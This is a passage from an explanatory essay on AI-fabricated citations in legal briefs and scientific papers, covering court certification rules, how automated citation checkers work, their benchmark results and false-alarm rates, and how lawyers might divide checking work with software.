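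The evidence on prompts suggests that the effect would fade. A certificate with the same wording on every filing is much like the repeated warnings that users dislike, and a firm can put it in a template. Mason's assistant filed the Chicago motion with an electronic signature that was already in place. Lawyers can also certify things that aren't true. In *Couvrette*, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a false certificate of their brief's word count, although any word processor could have given them the correct count.

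Rules that apply only to AI can also fail because the person signing may not know where the citations came from. Millan, who bought his brief from a freelancer, could have signed a statement that he had not used AI and believed it. Lawyers may also avoid disclosing AI use if they expect disclosure to make a judge more sceptical of their brief. The Florida rule avoids both problems because it applies to every citation, whatever tools the filer used.

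A more demanding certificate would list who opened each source, when, and which passage supports the claim. It would work more like a forcing function, because it is hard to name the passage without looking for it. At perhaps a minute each, 30 citations would add half an hour to the work of a lawyer who was already reading the cases. A dishonest lawyer could invent the entries, as Lindsay apparently invented her description of checking citations by hand, or ask an AI to fill them in. But the opponent and the judge's clerk could go straight to the listed passage, so they would check each citation faster and find a false entry quickly.

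## Automated citation checkers and the work they leave to people

Courts ask lawyers to certify that they have looked up their citations, and software can do much of that work. An automated checker extracts the citations from a document, looks each one up in a database and compares its details with the record it finds. Some checkers also retrieve the full text and have a language model judge whether the source supports the claim.

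### How a checker works and where it goes wrong

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker for scientific references that extracts, looks up and compares. A language model splits each reference into title, authors, journal and year. The software then searches Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers, and gives each possible match a score:

S = 0.60t + 0.25a + 0.15j

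where t and j are the similarity of the titles and journals, and a is the percentage of the listed authors whose surnames appear on the real paper. Each runs from 0 to 100, and the best match decides the result. A score of at least 80 counts as "verified", 60 to 79 as "partial" and anything lower as "likely hallucinated".

A reference with the exact title of a real paper but invented authors and the wrong journal scores 60, barely enough to count as "partial". But if the software fails to extract the authors, it uses the title score in place of the author score, so the same reference scores 85 and passes as verified.

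The team tested the tool on the 100 fabricated NeurIPS references that Ansari had analysed. The tool rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified. The titles of the 28 partial matches scored 93.6 on average, but their author lists scored only 8.1, so a checker that compared only titles would have passed most of them. Every reference in the test was fake, so the results don't show how often the tool flags real ones.

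Citation-checking software can make mistakes when extracting references from a paper, before it looks anything up. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, ran 5,514 references from 50 survey papers on AI through a checker and classed 939 of them, or 17%, as "phantoms". İlter attributes most of these, 737, to faults in extracting text from PDFs, which garbled references to real papers. Another 154 had a DOI that did not resolve, though the extraction had probably cut 29 of those DOIs short. Only 48 references, less than 1% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases.

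Lookups fail when the database is incomplete or the search is too crude. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a program that checks scientific manuscripts, was run on 27 papers and produced 1,334 warnings about whether references existed, or about 49 per paper. Most came from PDFs whose references had no DOI, so the program had to search by title. Its developers report no false alarms when a DOI is available, but that depends on extracting the DOI intact. Cleaning up the references also helps, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. A lookup can also wrongly succeed if the database has copied a false reference from another paper.

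Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the full text, which may be behind a paywall or lack page numbers. Even with the full text, the model can misinterpret it.

### How well checkers catch errors in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts, to test all of these steps on legal citations. They took 1,000 of the excerpts from real appeal briefs, including the passage about *Fletcher*, and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case held, which the team checked in Westlaw.

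In one test, GPT-5 checked 390 excerpts, both from memory and as an agent that could search CourtListener and the web. From memory, it caught 63.1% of the errors (its recall), and 42.9% of the errors it flagged were real (its precision). As an agent, it reached 82.8% recall and 47.6% precision.

Those figures come from the May 2026 version of the paper. In a June revision, Liu and colleagues reported somewhat different results for GPT-5 and added Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running the newer Opus 4.8 model.

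| | GPT-5 agent (May) | GPT-5 agent (June) | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors caught (recall) | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 47.6% | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Non-existent cases caught | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names caught | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoints caught | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotations caught | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
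| Misrepresented content caught | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Opus 4.8, the newer model, raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5 but missed more errors of every kind. A judge deciding whether to question a lawyer might prefer Opus 4.8, while a lawyer checking her own draft might prefer GPT-5, because a false alarm takes her only a few minutes to rule out.

The agents had trouble with pinpoint citations partly because they lacked database access. Nearly 20% of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In one excerpt, GPT-5 found the Supreme Court's decision in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and confirmed both quoted phrases. Its copy had no page markers, so after 28 steps it still couldn't confirm the pages.

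In their blog post, Liu and colleagues attribute the low pinpoint score entirely to missing access. That seems too strong, because GPT-5 later caught 52.8% of wrong pinpoints while Opus 4.8 caught only 3.6%, even though both could search CourtListener and the web. GPT-5 may have been more likely to flag a page it couldn't confirm, which would also produce more false alarms.

The agents also differed in how they treated 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. Claude Code often searched for the content of the decision instead of its Westlaw number. This avoids many false alarms, but it confirms only that the case exists, so a wrong Westlaw number could get through. A complete free database would help only if software were allowed to use it. When Liu and colleagues wrote their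 post, Canada's CanLII did not allow AI agents to search it.

The planted errors are also semi-synthetic, and some are probably easier to catch than real ones. To create non-existent cases, the team made up volume and page numbers in law report series that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A language model usually invents a case in a real series. A search for that case may find nothing, but so would a search for a real case missing from the database, so the perfect scores for non-existent cases are probably too optimistic.

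The altered quotations may be harder to catch than real misquotations, since the team changed only one or two words to synonyms. More than half of the misrepresented content comes from the 300 statements by language models, of which 258 were wrong. A checker that flagged all 300 would look very good at catching misrepresentation.

### How reference checkers for science compare

False alarms are an even bigger problem for the scientific tools that Badalova and Mayr tested in July 2026. They first checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems with 33. Some had wrong DOIs or mismatched authors, and others could not be verified. They then ran five checkers on all 104 references.

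| Checker | Problems caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Nearly a third of these references were faulty, which makes the last column look better than it would for most papers. In a list of 200 references with only 2% faulty, RefChecker would raise about 4 true alarms and 99 false ones if it performed as it did here. It would catch almost every faulty reference, but the author would have to recheck about half the list.

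These rates are uncertain because 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, and poor text extraction from a single PDF could produce many false alarms. The test may also have been unfair to HalRef, whose developer designed it for the layout of one family of conferences. Still, the technology news site The Decoder reports a similar problem in tests of commercial models, where GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of all genuine citations.

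Badalova and Mayr advise people to check flagged references by hand, comparing the DOI, title, authors and place of publication. In their study of computing papers, Denny and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated manual searches found no such work and some of its details were verifiably false.

That caution matters most when a flag could lead to a penalty. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, writes that arXiv may ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check AI-generated content, such as hallucinated references. A flag from any of these tools is much weaker evidence than that.

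### What a person does with the results

Suppose a brief has 200 citations, 4 of them false, and a checker catches 83% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. On average, it flags about 3 false citations and 10 good ones. There is a 53% chance that it misses at least one false citation.

None of the systems tested here did this well on both measures. A 5% false-alarm rate is far better than the 28% to 75% in Badalova and Mayr's test. In the legal benchmark, Opus 4.8 caught only 63% of the errors. About a quarter of all citations in that benchmark were false, so Opus 4.8's precision implies roughly 6 false alarms per 100 correct citations. GPT-5 caught 83% of the errors but raised about 30 false alarms per 100 correct citations. At that rate, the lawyer would have nearly 60 false alarms to check instead of 10.

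At the earlier assumption of 17 minutes to look up and read each source, checking the 13 flagged citations would take less than four hours, while checking all 200 would take 57. But after finding nothing wrong with most of the flagged citations, she may start to dismiss the others too quickly. She may also delete good cases to clear the warnings.

Each of the 187 unflagged citations has about a one in 275 chance of being false, down from one in 50 before the software ran. By the formula used earlier, reading an unflagged source is worth the $75 cost only if a misapplied citation would cause a loss of at least about $25,800, up from about $4,700 before the check. It is therefore reasonable to read fewer of these sources, except where a court requires lawyers to read them or the argument depends on the case.

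A checker could also add to automation bias. The lawyer already has a reason to accept each claim because an AI wrote it, and the absence of a flag gives her another. In the breast-screening study described earlier, AI prompts reduced readers' detection of cancers the AI had missed from 71% to 39%. The next table applies the same proportional drop to a lawyer who normally catches 80% of false citations, and assumes that she correctly judges every citation the checker flags.

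| How the lawyer works | False citations left, of 4 | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every source, with no checker | 0.8 | 57 |
| Opens only the flagged sources | 0.7 | 4 |
| Reads every source as carefully as before | 0.1 | 57 |
| Reads every source, but less carefully if it has no flag | 0.4 | up to 57 |

The checker still helps in the last row, despite the bias. But if she opens only the flagged sources and wrongly dismisses one in five of the true alarms, about 1.3 false citations remain, more than would remain if she read everything without a checker. She would still save more than 50 hours, so she may think it worthwhile.

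These figures are only illustrative, because the breast-screening study was small and the benchmarks tested software without a person reviewing its results. They are also based on the assumption that the missed errors are random, but the software would probably miss certain kinds, such as wrong pinpoint citations, and a lawyer who knew this could look for them specifically.

How the software reports its results could reduce the bias. In the June tests, GPT-5 used up its 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes before it had checked every citation. So a blank space beside a citation could mean that the software found a supporting passage, that it found the case but not the text, or that it never checked the citation. If the software reported these results separately and showed any passage it found, the lawyer would know which citations still needed checking.

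### Looking a source up and asking a model to review itself

A lookup gives the reviewer a record that exists independently of the draft. A model that reviews its own text without access to sources can't provide one, no matter how often it repeats the review. Its approval therefore adds little, as Schwartz found with *Varghese*.

GPT-5 caught 63.1% of the errors in LePhantomCite from memory, without any tools. But it had not written the excerpts, and some cited impossible law reports, which it could reject without a search. Liu and colleagues did not test how well it reviews its own drafts.

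Some methods ask a model the same question several times and treat inconsistent answers as a warning. Neralla and colleagues cite work in which Agrawal and colleagues did this by asking who wrote an article, on the theory that a model will list different authors each time if it has invented the article.

Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that a source is real or that a claim is true. Earlier researchers had labelled the 300 statements about court decisions by whether a model answered consistently on two attempts, and 115 were consistent. Liu and colleagues looked up all 300 and found that only 42 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent answers were wrong. The statements came from older models, and newer ones may do better, but a model can still repeat the same mistake.

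The GPT-5 agent is also a language model, but it can open the opinion and find the passage, so using a language model for the check is not a problem in itself. A law firm choosing a product should find out whether it retrieves each source and displays the relevant text, because "AI citation review" could also describe a product that does neither.

### Dividing the work between software and people

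Software could check whether each source exists, while people check what it means. Looking up citations is repetitive, and a person can easily confirm the result if the software links to the record. The agents also did best at this part. They were less reliable on meaning, and in the June tests they missed 17% of misrepresented content with GPT-5 and 34% with Opus 4.8. American lawyers have to read the authorities they cite anyway, and junior lawyers learn from doing so.

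This division also has people check where many of the remaining errors are likely to be. Tay says these errors are subtler and include real papers cited for claims they don't support and small bibliographic mistakes copied from the source index. A person has to read the paper to find the first kind. A lookup may also miss the second kind if the checker uses the same faulty index.

But a lawyer who sees that all 200 cases exist may feel that the checking is finished, and leave every misapplied citation in the brief. Existence checks aren't fully automatic either, since someone with access to a commercial database may have to look up the cases that CourtListener doesn't have.

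The argument for having software check meaning as well is that often nobody else will. Reading an average appeal brief in Liu's collection against its sources would take about 22 hours. A checker that catches even two thirds of the misrepresented content is much better than a lawyer who reads none of the cases. People who do read the cases can also miss errors, such as those the GPT-5 agent found in pre-2022 briefs.

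The main drawbacks are false alarms and the temptation to stop reading anything that isn't flagged. We also don't know how often the agents' alarms about meaning were right, because the precision figures combine every kind of error and the models didn't label which kind they had found. If most of the false alarms concerned meaning, they would be slow to resolve, since a lawyer has to read the opinion to dismiss one.

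A sensible compromise is to have software look up every citation and check whether the case supports the point it's cited for, but hide its findings on the most important cases until the lawyer has read them. In a 30-citation brief, she might read ten such cases in two and a half hours. For the other 20, she could rely on the passages the software displayed and open the full opinion if a passage wasn't enough to decide. She would still have to read those cases before filing in a court that follows *Park v. Kim*, but she would know which ones to read most carefully.

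Researchers could test this by giving lawyers the same briefs with no checker, one that checks only whether citations exist, one that shows all its verdicts at once, or one that hides them at first. The most useful measure would be how many of the errors missed by the software the lawyers caught. If they caught fewer when the verdicts were visible from the start, hiding them at first would be worth the inconvenience.
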